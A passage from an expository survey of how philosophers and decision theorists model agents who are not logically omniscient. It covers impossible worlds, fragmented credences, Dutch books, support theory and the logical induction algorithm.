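The general result, which Jeffrey reached with help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, requires a weaker assumption than independence. A theory gains support by implying the truth about a subject if the agent was not already sure that the theory implied nothing false about the subject, and if learning that the theory implied something about the subject would not by itself have made her more doubtful of the theory.

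The second condition is there because of cases like Jeffrey's theory of acupuncture. If the theory turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift (a small change that gravity makes to the wavelength of light), that would count against it. A theory of acupuncture that implies facts about gravity probably implies everything, and so is inconsistent.

This improves on Garber because we can check the conditions against what a scientist thought at the time. But they cover only strict implication, and many explanations merely make the evidence probable. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, extended Garber's approach to those cases. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, by David Kinney, argues that each of these extensions is either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

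### Proofs that leave some doubt

In Pettigrew's account, learning eliminates worlds, and conditioning never brings an eliminated world back. This creates a problem if, for example, Hana proves a theorem correctly and then hears that somebody might have drugged her coffee. If her proof ruled out every world in which the theorem is false, she must stay certain of the theorem whatever she hears later. If it did not, because she always had some doubt about her own reasoning, then hardly anyone ever rules out a world by reasoning.

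Jeffrey gave a rule for updating credences on evidence that falls short of certainty. In an example he borrowed from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think each equally likely. When the voice begins, your credence that it is Gielgud rises to about 0.9, though you can't state anything about the sound that you are now certain of. Under Jeffrey's rule, you reset your credences about who is reading, then find your credence in any other proposition by averaging its credences conditional on each reader, weighted by the new values. The rule is correct when hearing the voice leaves those conditional credences unchanged.

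The same rule can describe a truth table that may contain mistakes. If Ben is only 95% sure that he filled it in correctly, he can give a total weight of 0.95 to the two worlds where the sentences agree and 0.05 to the world where only *p* is true. His credence in the long sentence becomes 0.95 × 0.45/0.85, or about 0.50, and his credence in *p* is 0.05 higher, at about 0.55. The gap between his prices shrinks from 15 cents to 5. Because no world's weight has dropped to zero, bad news about his coffee could widen the gap again. This is a clear advantage over ordinary coherence, which doesn't allow such a response. However, Ben now keeps different prices for equivalent tickets after a correct proof, for the same reason as Hana.

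### When ignorance is worth curing

Pettigrew, like Hacking before him, uses Good's theorem about the value of information to answer the worry that Ben has no reason to think harder if he may leave open any world he hasn't ruled out. Once Ben has the answer to a question, he can still choose whatever he would have chosen without it. For each possible answer, he will pick the option that is best by his updated credences, and his present credences are a weighted average of the updated ones. So he expects free information to leave him at least as well off, and better off if some answer he thinks possible would change his choice.

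Suppose a bookmaker offers Ben the pair of bets in the first table, take it or leave it. If he decides at once, the pair is worth nothing to him by his own weights. Suppose he draws up the truth table first. He has credence 0.85 that it will show that the sentences agree, in which case he will decline, and credence 0.15 that it will show that they don't, in which case he will accept and win 85 cents. The expected gain from checking is 0.15 × 85 = 12.75 cents. That may not be worth a minute's work to him, but for tickets with a prize of $1,000 the expected gain is $127.50, so he should check.

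Ben could have found his mistake without spending even the minute. His credence in *p* is 0.15 higher than his credence in the long sentence, so any weights that match his credences must put at least 0.15 on a world where *p* is true and the long sentence is false. He could have ruled that world out by remembering that a conditional is true whenever its consequent is. If he had made the opposite mistake and had a higher credence in the long sentence than in *p*, he would have needed Peirce's law to correct it, and his ignorance would have been easier to excuse.

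The theorem also removes the earlier objection that no coherent agent could have Eve's credence of one tenth about the billionth digit of π. She can coherently have it if she leaves open ten worlds, one for each digit. Her estimate that knowing the digit is worth 18 cents is then legitimate, and she is right not to spend $5 to learn it.

Pettigrew considers it an advantage that he does not have to distinguish obvious logical truths from subtle ones. When several sets of weights fit a person's credences, he requires that person to do the reasoning only if it is worth the effort on every set.

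An ideal agent can reason at no cost, but whether it must therefore be logically omniscient depends on which version of the theorem we use. The practical version permits, but does not require, the agent to gather free information that will never affect a decision, and many logical truths never will. A second version measures the benefit in accuracy instead of money, so any free answer that might change a credence is worth having. Pettigrew needs this second version to argue that omniscience is required, and even then it is required only for sentences on which the agent has an opinion.

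An ideal agent with Ben's prices would therefore still be at fault, because it would have failed to do a piece of reasoning. That is close to Zynda's diagnosis. But Pettigrew criticizes the agent for passing up better decisions and more accurate credences, whereas Armendt took the rule against giving one thing two different values to be basic.

### If any world may be left open

Joachim has credence 0.6 that Sarah is an astrophysicist and an activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. Personal Probabilism permits these credences if he has not ruled out a world where the first claim is true and the second false, and gives that world a weight of at least 0.3. Nobody who understands "and" should take such a world seriously. Pettigrew can say that Joachim could rule it out in a moment. But if none of Joachim's bets or decisions depend on Sarah's career, even a moment's thought may bring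 no practical benefit. Pettigrew would then have to appeal to accuracy, and his account does not say how much effort a given gain in accuracy is worth. Most people would say there is something wrong with Joachim's credences whether or not they were worth correcting.

Dogramaci raised a related worry that norms of this kind are empty, because for any proposition, there might be someone who has not ruled out its being false. Pettigrew replies that this confuses two claims. There may be no sentence that everyone must be certain of, but for each person there can still be sentences that person must be certain of. For example, he has derived (*p* → *q*) → (not *q* → not *p*) many times while teaching logic, so he has ruled out every world in which it is false. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would violate the norm. This reply shows that such norms are not empty, but it does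 not give a minimum of logic that every thinker has to respect.

*Impossible worlds and partial belief* (Elliott 2019) raises a different difficulty. In the usual formal theory, every set of worlds is a proposition. Elliott argues that once we add impossible worlds, most of these propositions are in an important sense inexpressible. Ben, for example, might try to pick out the world where only *p* is true with the obvious sentence, "*p*, and the long sentence is false". But if he hasn't yet worked out how that new sentence is related to its parts, it too may be true or false in each of his worlds, so it fails to pick out the one he wanted. Pettigrew avoids the worst of this because he doesn't require agents to have a credence in every set of worlds.

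### If obvious logic is built in

Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, proved that, given certain standard conditions, no model can let people leave open worlds that break logic subtly while excluding all worlds that break it blatantly. Such a compromise would be appealing because it would count Joachim as incoherent but not someone who doubted an unproved theorem. Under those conditions, however, attempts to model moderately competent agents end up describing agents who are either logically omniscient or hardly able to reason at all.

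The difficulty arises from long chains of obvious steps. Suppose each line of a sixty-line proof is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one obvious step. If the premises are true in some world and the conclusion is false, then some line of the proof must be the first false one. That line is not a premise, so it follows by an obvious step from earlier lines that are all true. The world therefore violates logic blatantly at that line, however subtle the falsity of the conclusion seemed. Excluding every world that violates an obvious step thus also excludes every world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In first-order logic every consequence has a proof made of such steps, so only the logically possible worlds are left.

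This reasoning assumes that each world makes every line of the proof true or false, but Pettigrew's worlds need to assign truth values only to the sentences in which the agent has credences. A person with opinions about the premises and the conclusion, but none about the roughly fifty lines in between, can leave open a world in which the conclusion is false without violating any obvious step among the sentences she has considered. This is a good answer, but the problem returns once she has formed an opinion about each line, even if she did so over several years and never put the lines together.

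Pettigrew considers a similar objection. A person must be certain of any sentence that is true in every world she has left open, but she might not have noticed that it is true in all of them. He replies that this can't happen, because nobody rules out all the worlds in which a sentence is false without realizing it. Christensen's Kelly seems to be a counterexample. Years earlier, she had ruled out the worlds where people near grizzly cubs are safe. When she saw the grizzly cub, she also ruled out the worlds where she was not near one. She is in danger in every world that remains, but she hasn't noticed. It is reasonable to require Kelly to be certain that she is in danger, because she is only one step from that conclusion, but if she were sixty steps away, the same requirement would again be a demand for omniscience.

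Skipper and Bjerring want to model agents who are logically competent without being omniscient. In *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* (2020), they object that some proposals merely replace omniscience with another logical idealization, while others give up logical competence entirely. Their model in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* describes both what someone believes now and what she could come to believe by further reasoning. Pettigrew regards their work on how a person arrives at a logical truth as complementary to his own account of how she should then adjust her credences.

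The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026, doubts that adding impossible worlds helps much. He describes a chess player who overlooks a threat although he knew that the opposing bishop could move to the relevant square. The player had all the information he needed but had not put it together. Schwarz thinks that a theory of such failures has to explain how people store information and retrieve it when they act, and that revised probability theories reproduce only the surface data. His objection applies to Ben's case. A weight of 0.15 on a rainy world where the long sentence is false yields exactly the prices that Ben named, but he never pictured such a world and judged it 15% likely. He knew how the arrow works but didn't use that knowledge when asked for a price.

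## Agents whose credences depend on the question put to them

People may make mistakes like Ben's and the chess player's because they do not consult all their beliefs each time they act. In 1982, David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions, so he did not notice that the three conflicted. Robert Stalnaker suggested in *Inquiry* (1984) that a person may act on a coherent picture of the world each time without using the same picture every time, and philosophers call such a mind fragmented.

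### A credence function for each occasion

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) turned this idea into a decision theory. One of their examples is a crossword puzzle that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. One solver writes DREAMT at once. The other is stuck, although she can spell "dreamt", uses it in essays, and would say yes if asked whether it is an English word ending in MT. She can use the information for those purposes but not for filling in the blanks.

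Elga and Rayo therefore describe an agent with an access table instead of a single set of credences. Each row pairs a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the agent has to choose, with a coherent probability function. Their rule is that an agent in a given choice condition should maximize expected utility by the function in that row. If the table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule. Ben's table might include these two rows:

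| Choice condition | Credence in rain | Credence that "(*p* → *q*) → *p*" is true |
|---|---|---|
| He glances at the long sentence as a whole | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| He works through its parts | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first row can be coherent because its function is defined over possible worlds, and what a sentence means can vary between worlds. In some rainy worlds people use the arrow differently, so the long sentence is false there. Pettigrew explained the same prices with personally possible worlds, some of which violate the laws of logic, but Elga and Rayo explain them without impossible worlds.

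### Obvious logic, a little at a time

Elga and Rayo want to fault mistakes like Joachim's without faulting doubts about a difficult theorem. Like Bjerring, they face the problem that a chain of obvious steps can lead to a conclusion that is far from obvious. So they require each row to contain only the obvious logic of the sentences the agent is attending to in that condition.

The main requirements, for any sentences A and B that have the agent's attention, are:

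1. The credences in A and in "not A" add up to 1.
2. The credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B, minus the credence in "A and B".
3. The credence in "A and B" is no higher than the credence in A or the credence in B.

An agent who met these conditions for every sentence, and recognized every logical consequence, would be logically omniscient, but one who meets them only locally may have much to discover. Gottlob Frege understood the logical system he invented, but did not realize that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. On this account, Frege was competent because each obvious step appeared somewhere in his table, but he missed the contradiction because no single row contained all the steps.

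Even the local version can be demanding. Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the example of a poker player who is considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. His credences are 4/52 in an ace, 13/52 in a heart and 1/52 in the ace of hearts. The second condition then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "ace or heart", and many people would excuse him for not seeing that immediately. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of their model, and they doubt that any concise mathematical definition could match what ordinary people find obvious.

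### Watson and the disguised contradiction

In their main example, Professor Moriarty has an associate offer John Watson a ticket for £5. It pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson cannot see that at a glance. Suppose his initial credence in it is 0.1. The ticket is then worth £10 to him, so if he had to decide at once, he ought to buy it.

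But he can also stop and think. He might reason as follows.

1. He attends to S and "not W", and becomes certain that "S and not W" is true exactly when both of them are.
2. He attends to "S and not W" together with S, and sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is. So the left half of the sentence says that it is sunny.
3. In the same way, he sees that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is.
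4. The right half also says that it is not both windy and sunny. So it can be true only if it is windy and not sunny.
5. The two halves cannot both be true, so his credence in the whole sentence falls to 0 and he declines the ticket.

At each step, Watson conditions every row of his table on what he has just noticed, so he keeps the result after his attention moves on. This assumes that he forgets nothing. Elga and Rayo make the assumption only for simplicity, and it is not true of the crossword solver.

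Elga and Rayo treat thinking as one more option when they ask whether Watson should think at all. If he buys at once, his expected gain is £5. If he expects to find out whether the sentence is true before he decides, he will buy only if it is, and his expected gain is 0.1 × £95 = £9.50. So he should think if the effort costs him less than £4.50. Pettigrew used Good's theorem in a similar way, but Elga and Rayo also apply the rule to each step of his thinking. Watson can attend to a new part of the sentence, go back to an old part, or enjoy a childhood memory. He should choose the new part if he expects it to help and cares enough about the money.

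The regress that troubled Savage also arises here. Elga and Rayo do not claim to have solved it, though they too treat the rule as an outside description rather than a calculation Watson has to make.

### Where the logical error is now

On this theory, Ben's credences are coherent both when he glances at the long sentence and when he works through it. His mistake is that he did not use in one state the information available to him in the other. The word "implicit" suits this mistake because Ben already had the information he needed. The theory also changes what it means to value one option twice. In Armendt's divided-mind inconsistency, two evaluations both guide choice at the same time. A fragmented agent also has both dispositions at once, but only one of them guides any particular choice.

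Fragmentation can also explain Clara's credences. Suppose that when she thinks about single faces of the die, her credences are 0.2 in five, 0.2 in six and therefore 0.4 in "five or six". When someone asks her only about "five or six", she uses a different row and her credence is 0.3. We can then show, without the package principle, that she values one arrangement in two ways. We could tell her apart from the Clara who followed Schmeidler's rule by asking each, while she is thinking about the separate faces, what she would pay for a ticket on "five or six". The fragmented Clara would answer 40 cents and the other 30.

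However, the theory gives Zynda's argument little support. It assumes that every row of an access table is coherent, so it can describe incoherence only as a failure to connect coherent states. Such a table has no row for the Clara who followed Schmeidler's rule, but that does not show that she is impossible or irrational.

It is also unclear what Ben's credence in the long sentence is. Elga and Rayo do not identify a person's beliefs with the contents of any row. The stuck solver believes that "dreamt" is an English word because most of her behaviour fits that belief, even though her behaviour in front of the crossword does not. By the same standard, Ben may have no single credence in the long sentence, so it is harder to say whether he is coherent than whether each row is.

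Critics of fragmentation worry that it explains too little. If theorists could add a new row for every wording of every question, they could fit almost any set of prices, and the table would just list what the agent does. Elga and Rayo answer that the choice conditions should be fine enough to capture the agent's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically. This is sensible, but it leaves theorists a lot of freedom.

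Rival theories that use incoherent credences in sentences have their own difficulty with wording. Suppose a theorist uses such credences to work out the value of a pianist's pressing a key with the ring finger of her left hand. The answer may depend on whether he describes that finger as the second from the left or the fourth from the right, so he needs a principle for choosing between the descriptions. Within a row of an access table, both descriptions pick out the same possible worlds and so receive the same value, though the wording can still affect which row applies.

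### Deciding separately and deciding together

Fragmented agents look easy to exploit, because a bookmaker who chooses the wording may also be choosing the row. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) asks how people can protect themselves from sure losses. He calls an agent disunified if she decides on each offer separately instead of choosing among packages of offers. Unlike Elga and Rayo's fragmented agents, a disunified agent may have just one set of credences.

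Rabinowicz argues that anyone who is competent in logic and arithmetic and prefers to be better off can be exploited only if she is disunified. Clara, for example, is safe from the bookmaker's three bets if she considers them together. On this view, a Dutch book gives you a reason to obey the axioms of probability only if you want to be able to decide on offers one at a time. Like Schick, Rabinowicz doubts the package principle, so he rejects Skyrms's charge that someone like Clara is logically confused.

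Deciding jointly protects Clara but not Ben. He could consider his two tickets together and still think the pair a fair gamble, because he has not noticed that they are equivalent. Rabinowicz notes that deciding jointly also cannot help someone who misprices a single ticket on a logical truth, since there is only one offer to consider. This suggests a test for logical error. Someone who considers all the offers together, prefers more money to less, and still accepts a sure loss must have made a mistake in logic or arithmetic.

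Deciding on offers jointly is harder when they come at different times. Thorstad's sensible car buyer preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose she owns car C, and a dealer will make her three offers. Each time, he offers to swap her car for the one she prefers to it, at the difference in price plus a $10 fee. If she refuses, he repeats the offer next time. Rabinowicz shows that an agent with circular preferences will accept every swap in a set-up like this, even if she knows the whole schedule in advance.

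| Exchanges made | Car she ends up with | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | $0 |
| 1 | B | $10 |
| 2 | A | $20 |
| 3 | C | $30 |

She prefers each row of the table to the row above it, so she will accept the third offer whichever car she has by then. Knowing this, she sees at the second offer that accepting will lead to one more exchange in total than refusing, and she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept the first offer. She ends up with the car she started with and $30 less.

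If the dealer left for good after her first refusal, foresight would save her from the full loss. She would exchange C for B and then stop, because she would see that another exchange would lead her back to C. Foresight is not enough to prevent the full loss when the dealer keeps coming back. She would avoid it if she could decide on all three offers at the start, since keeping C is better than keeping C and paying $30, but people cannot always commit themselves in advance.

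Isaac Levi objected that it is always irrational to ignore available options, including packages of offers. If so, the agent's mistake in these examples is not considering the offers together, and the examples give her no reason to have coherent credences. Rabinowicz replied, it seems correctly, that everyone ignores some options, because a choice can always be described in more detail. He conceded that someone who treats simultaneous offers separately must put on "artificial blinkers", and he therefore thought ordinary Dutch books less compelling than those spread over time. He may have conceded too much, because if people can attend to only a few sentences at once, as Elga and Rayo suppose, it is quite natural for them to decide on simultaneous offers separately.

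### Preferences between descriptions

Another approach drops the assumption that an agent has coherent states and starts from her preferences between descriptions. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) consider tickets that pay a fixed prize if at least one statement on a list is true. They say that a buyer perceives that X implies Y if adding X to a list that already contains Y never makes the ticket more valuable to her.

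They illustrate the definition with a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Subjects read about a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Eighty-five percent of them thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is the mistake Joachim made about Sarah. Someone who makes it would presumably pay more for a ticket that lists both statements than for one that lists only "bank teller". If so, she does not see that the longer statement implies the shorter one.

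She may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or she may have read "and" as "or". A second pair of tickets can distinguish these explanations. One ticket lists only "bank teller and feminist", and the other lists both "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller". If she takes "bank teller" to exclude feminists, she will pay more for the second ticket because it gives her an extra way to win. If she reads "and" as "or", the second ticket adds no way to win, so she will pay the same for both.

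Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that such an agent can be represented under very weak conditions. If she considers every ticket at least as good as itself and her preferences are transitive, some set of states reproduces exactly the implications she perceives. Unlike Savage's theory, theirs constructs the states from the agent's choices, and some of those states may break the laws of logic.

The agent's misunderstanding can keep her from preferring the better of two contracts. Suppose one contract pays $4 if Linda is a bank teller and $2 if she is not. A second pays $3 if she is "a bank teller" or "a bank teller and a feminist", and $1 if she is not a bank teller. The first pays a dollar more in every case. But an agent who takes "bank teller" to exclude feminists thinks that "not a bank teller" and "a bank teller and a feminist" could both be true. If they were, the first contract would pay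 $2, and she cannot tell whether the second would pay $1 or $3. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin suppose that she is cautious, and prefers one contract only if its worst reading has a higher expected payoff than the other's best reading. If she thinks the probability that both descriptions are true is above one half, she will not prefer the first contract.

Their theory also allows a kind of learning that eliminates no states. When someone realizes that one statement implies another, she can keep the same states and change which statements are true in them. Ben can learn from his truth table in this way without becoming less confident of rain. Suppose he keeps the world in which it rains and the long sentence is false, with its weight of 0.15, but now counts the long sentence as true there. His credence in the long sentence then rises from 0.45 to 0.60, and his credence in rain stays at the value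 he took from the forecast.

That seems the better response, but Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's theory requires only that Ben keep the implications he already perceived. He could do that by counting *p* as false in the middle world, which would lower his credence in rain to 0.45.

### Spelling out the causes of death

People's judgements can also depend on wording even when they would readily agree that two descriptions cover the same cases. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked 120 Stanford undergraduates about causes of death in the United States. Half judged the probability that a person picked at random from the previous year's deaths had died of each cause on a list. The other half judged the percentage of deaths due to each cause. Some lists had a single entry for natural causes, while others divided it into three. No student judged both versions. The table gives the average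 probabilities.

| Cause of death | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| Heart disease | 22% |
| Cancer | 18% |
| Some other natural cause | 33% |
| Sum of these three | 73% |
| Natural causes, as a single entry | 58% |

Clara's credences have the same pattern. But the experiment compared different groups, so it did not show any one student giving two values to the same event. Still, if the groups were otherwise alike, many of the students would have answered differently had they received the other list.

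Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach support to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The judged probability of one description against an alternative is its share of their combined support. Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, so the probability of natural causes is 6/10. Spelling out the natural causes reminds people of cases they had overlooked. If this raises the support for natural causes to 9, their probability rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. If spelling out the unnatural causes instead raises their support from 4 to 6, the probability of natural causes falls to 6/12.

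With only two descriptions, the shares always add up to 1. Tversky and Koehler found that people's judgements also added up to 1 in this case, but not when the possibilities were divided more finely. The departure from additivity was smaller when people judged percentages than when they judged probabilities.

Later research shows that more detail does not always raise a judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing atypical examples, such as rare diseases, can lower it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) discusses experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it, and tests whether they had misread those probabilities. The experimenters supplied these probabilities, whereas Tversky and Koehler asked people to judge them.

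The registered replication *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* tested a related effect. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that people tend to spread their confidence evenly over whatever cases a question brings to mind. The replication found this effect in most of the scenarios it tested, but the effect was weaker than in the original, and two parts of the original received no consistent support. The replication did not repeat the study of causes of death, but its results make it more plausible that the way a question divides the possibilities affects the answers, by an amount that varies with the question.

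Because of such effects, a definition of implication based on prices can misdescribe what an agent knows. A student surely knows that heart disease is a natural cause of death. But if reading "heart disease" reminds her how common it is, she may pay more for a ticket that lists both "natural causes" and "heart disease" than for one that lists only "natural causes". By Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's definition, she does not perceive that heart disease implies a natural cause. Elga and Rayo's theory describes her better, because the longer list gives her access to what she already knew about how common heart disease is.

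## Coherence for agents with limited computing power

Elga and Rayo required an agent to respect only the obvious logic of the sentences she is attending to. Haim Gaifman had already proposed a similar limit in "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004). His agent has credences in a finite set of sentences, and these need to respect only the logical relations she can establish with a limited set of proofs. If two sentences are equivalent but none of those proofs shows it, she can give them different credences and still be coherent in Gaifman's sense.

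Suppose Olga wonders whether a certain 100-digit number ending in 7 is prime. About one in 92 such numbers is prime, so 1/92 seems a sensible credence. Ordinary coherence forbids it, as it did Eve's credence of one tenth about a digit of π, but Gaifman's standard allows it as long as she has no proof either way. If she then adds up the digits and finds that the number is not divisible by 3, her credence should rise to about 1/61, because she has excluded a third of the candidates, none of them prime.

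But coherence over a small stock of sentences would also allow Olga a credence of 0.9. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this objection to Hacking's proposal, which relaxes the rules until the agent finds a proof but gives no guidance on what she should believe before then. The paper also provides a standard for good guesses, based on a reasoner's whole history of credences instead of a single day's.

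### Prices, proofs and traders

The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone if he knows a single logical fact that she doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues also use a bookmaker in their theory, but they limit his computing power. The theory has four parts.

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence.
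2. A deductive process slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
3. A world is plausible on a given day if it obeys the truth tables and makes every sentence on the list true. Many plausible worlds are logically impossible, but the list has not yet ruled them out.
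4. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficient if a computer can work out the orders for day *n* in polynomial time, measured in *n*.

A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day. A reasoner that no efficient trader exploits is called a logical inductor.

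Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The proof appears on day 4.

| Day | Shares held | Total cost | Lowest plausible gain | Highest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | +$1.50 |
| 4 | 4 | $2.00 | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

The trader exploits the reasoner because its gains grow without limit while it never risks more than $1.50. If the list never settled the sentence, the trader's possible losses would grow without limit along with its possible gains, so it would not exploit the reasoner.

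A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the list contains "A or B", but the axioms prove neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares in each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. This is why *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) distinguishes the theory from a simple prediction market that pays out when someone proves a sentence. In such a market, the price of a sentence would measure only the chance that someone will prove it. The prices of an unprovable sentence and its equally unprovable negation would both fall to zero, whereas in a logical inductor they end up adding to $1.

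### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor can be computed and gave an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates the traders, combines them into one, and searches for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

1. List every pair of a computer program and a time limit that is polynomial in *n*. Stop any program that exceeds its limit. This gives a list that includes every efficient trader.
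2. Give each trader a budget, and shrink its orders whenever they could lose more than the budget in a plausible world. Do this separately for budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
3. Add the traders together, with weights that halve at each step down the list and with each extra dollar of budget. On day *n*, only the first *n* traders take part.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day in any world at all.

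The daily limits add up to less than $1, so the combined trader cannot exploit the prices. The combined trader's holdings include a fixed fraction of each efficient trader's holdings, and the rest can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

An example with one sentence and two traders illustrates the fourth step. At a price of *x* dollars, the first trader wants 0.8 − *x* shares and the second wants 0.4 − *x*, where a negative number means a sale. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, their combined order is 0.5 × (0.8 − *x*) + 0.25 × (0.4 − *x*) = 0.5 − 0.75*x*. This is zero when *x* is two thirds, so the price is about 67 cents, and the first trader buys exactly what the second sells. A trader that has gained money can place larger orders, and one that has used up its budget must stop, so the price gradually reflects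 the rules that have worked.

With many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of others. The prices can be adjusted by raising the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment, provided that the orders change gradually as prices change. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

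The condition that trades change gradually with price is essential. For example, a share in the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents could profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader to respond continuously to prices, and prove that an inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 50 cents.

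### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the proofs show that if an inductor's prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could repeatedly make money from the fault.

For example, each sentence's price converges to a single value. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share low and sell it high, gaining more than 20 cents per cycle while risking at most 40.

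The limiting prices are also coherent. If the prices of two incompatible sentences and of "one or the other" settled at figures like Clara's, a trader could make the bookmaker's three bets every day once the list showed that the sentences were incompatible. Similar trades enforce the axiom about logical truths. These are the bets from the Dutch book arguments, except that the trader must be able to repeat them forever.

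A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. If its price fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents and so on, spending at most $1 in total on more and more shares, each of which might be worth $1. Greco thought that only a logically omniscient agent could always stay open-minded in this way while rejecting every contradiction. A logical inductor does both in the limit, though it isn't logically omniscient on any day.

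When there is a pattern, an inductor can learn to price sentences accurately before they are proved. A simpler computer could price every sentence at 0 until a proof appeared, then change the price to $1. Suppose a certain program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input *n*, running the program proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2, though that may take far more than *n* days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day *n* of the sentence about input *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however slow the program is. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy at 90 cents, wait for the proof and collect the 10-cent profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones.

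The inductor's prices also come to reflect relations between sentences before it can determine which sentences are true. For example, its prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1, even if it cannot predict which output will appear.

### The digits of π

Eve thought one tenth was a sensible credence that a remote digit of π is 7. The corresponding theorem about inductors concerns an infinite sequence of digits. The sentence for day *n* is "the digit of π at position A(*n*) is 7", where A is a version of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4) is already too large to write out in decimal. The sentences are short, but nobody could compute the digits in time. Assume that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient rule, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, selects days on which the long-run frequency of 7s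 is higher or lower than that.

Suppose the price of each day's sentence on that day repeatedly fell to 8 cents. A trader could buy one share each time, and wait for the deductive process to settle that bet before making another. By assumption, the long-run proportion of 7s is the same whichever days it chooses, so 1,000 shares would cost $80 and pay about $100. The trader might lose a limited amount early on, but its gains would then grow without end. If the price kept rising to 12 cents, the trader could sell instead. Since no efficient trader can exploit an inductor, the price on day *n* of that day's sentence approaches 10 cents.

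The price of each sentence later moves towards $1 or $0, when the deductive process reaches the digit, perhaps after an unimaginably long time. So the inductor's guesses about new digits stay near one tenth while its old guesses slowly turn into knowledge. Savage had asked for a theory that permits this uncertainty about new digits without giving up the eventual knowledge of old ones.

### Coherence in the limit and errors on the way

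Unlike the ideal agent in Zynda's argument, which is coherent at every moment, a logical inductor may be incoherent every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change an inductor's prices in any way on finitely many days, it is still an inductor. On day 23, for instance, it could price every sentence at 0, including "1 + 1 = 2".

Ben priced two equivalent tickets at 60 and 45 cents. Every plausible world obeys the truth tables, so a trader who bought the cheaper ticket and sold the more expensive one would gain 15 cents a day from the start. Ben would fail the criterion if he kept these prices forever, but not if he corrected them after a year, because this trader's profit would then stop at $54.75. The criterion therefore rules out a policy of never correcting a double valuation, but it cannot be used to show that Ben's prices today are mistaken, which is the kind of error Zynda's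 argument was about.

The criterion also counts errors that a limited reasoner could not find. Leo had a credence of 0.5 in an unproved logical truth with sixty letters. The rule "buy one share in this sentence every day" takes almost no computing power to follow, and it would exploit Leo if he never changed his price, even though nobody following it could say why it works. An efficient trader is one that a limited reasoner could imitate, which is a much weaker condition than the reasoner having reason to adopt it.

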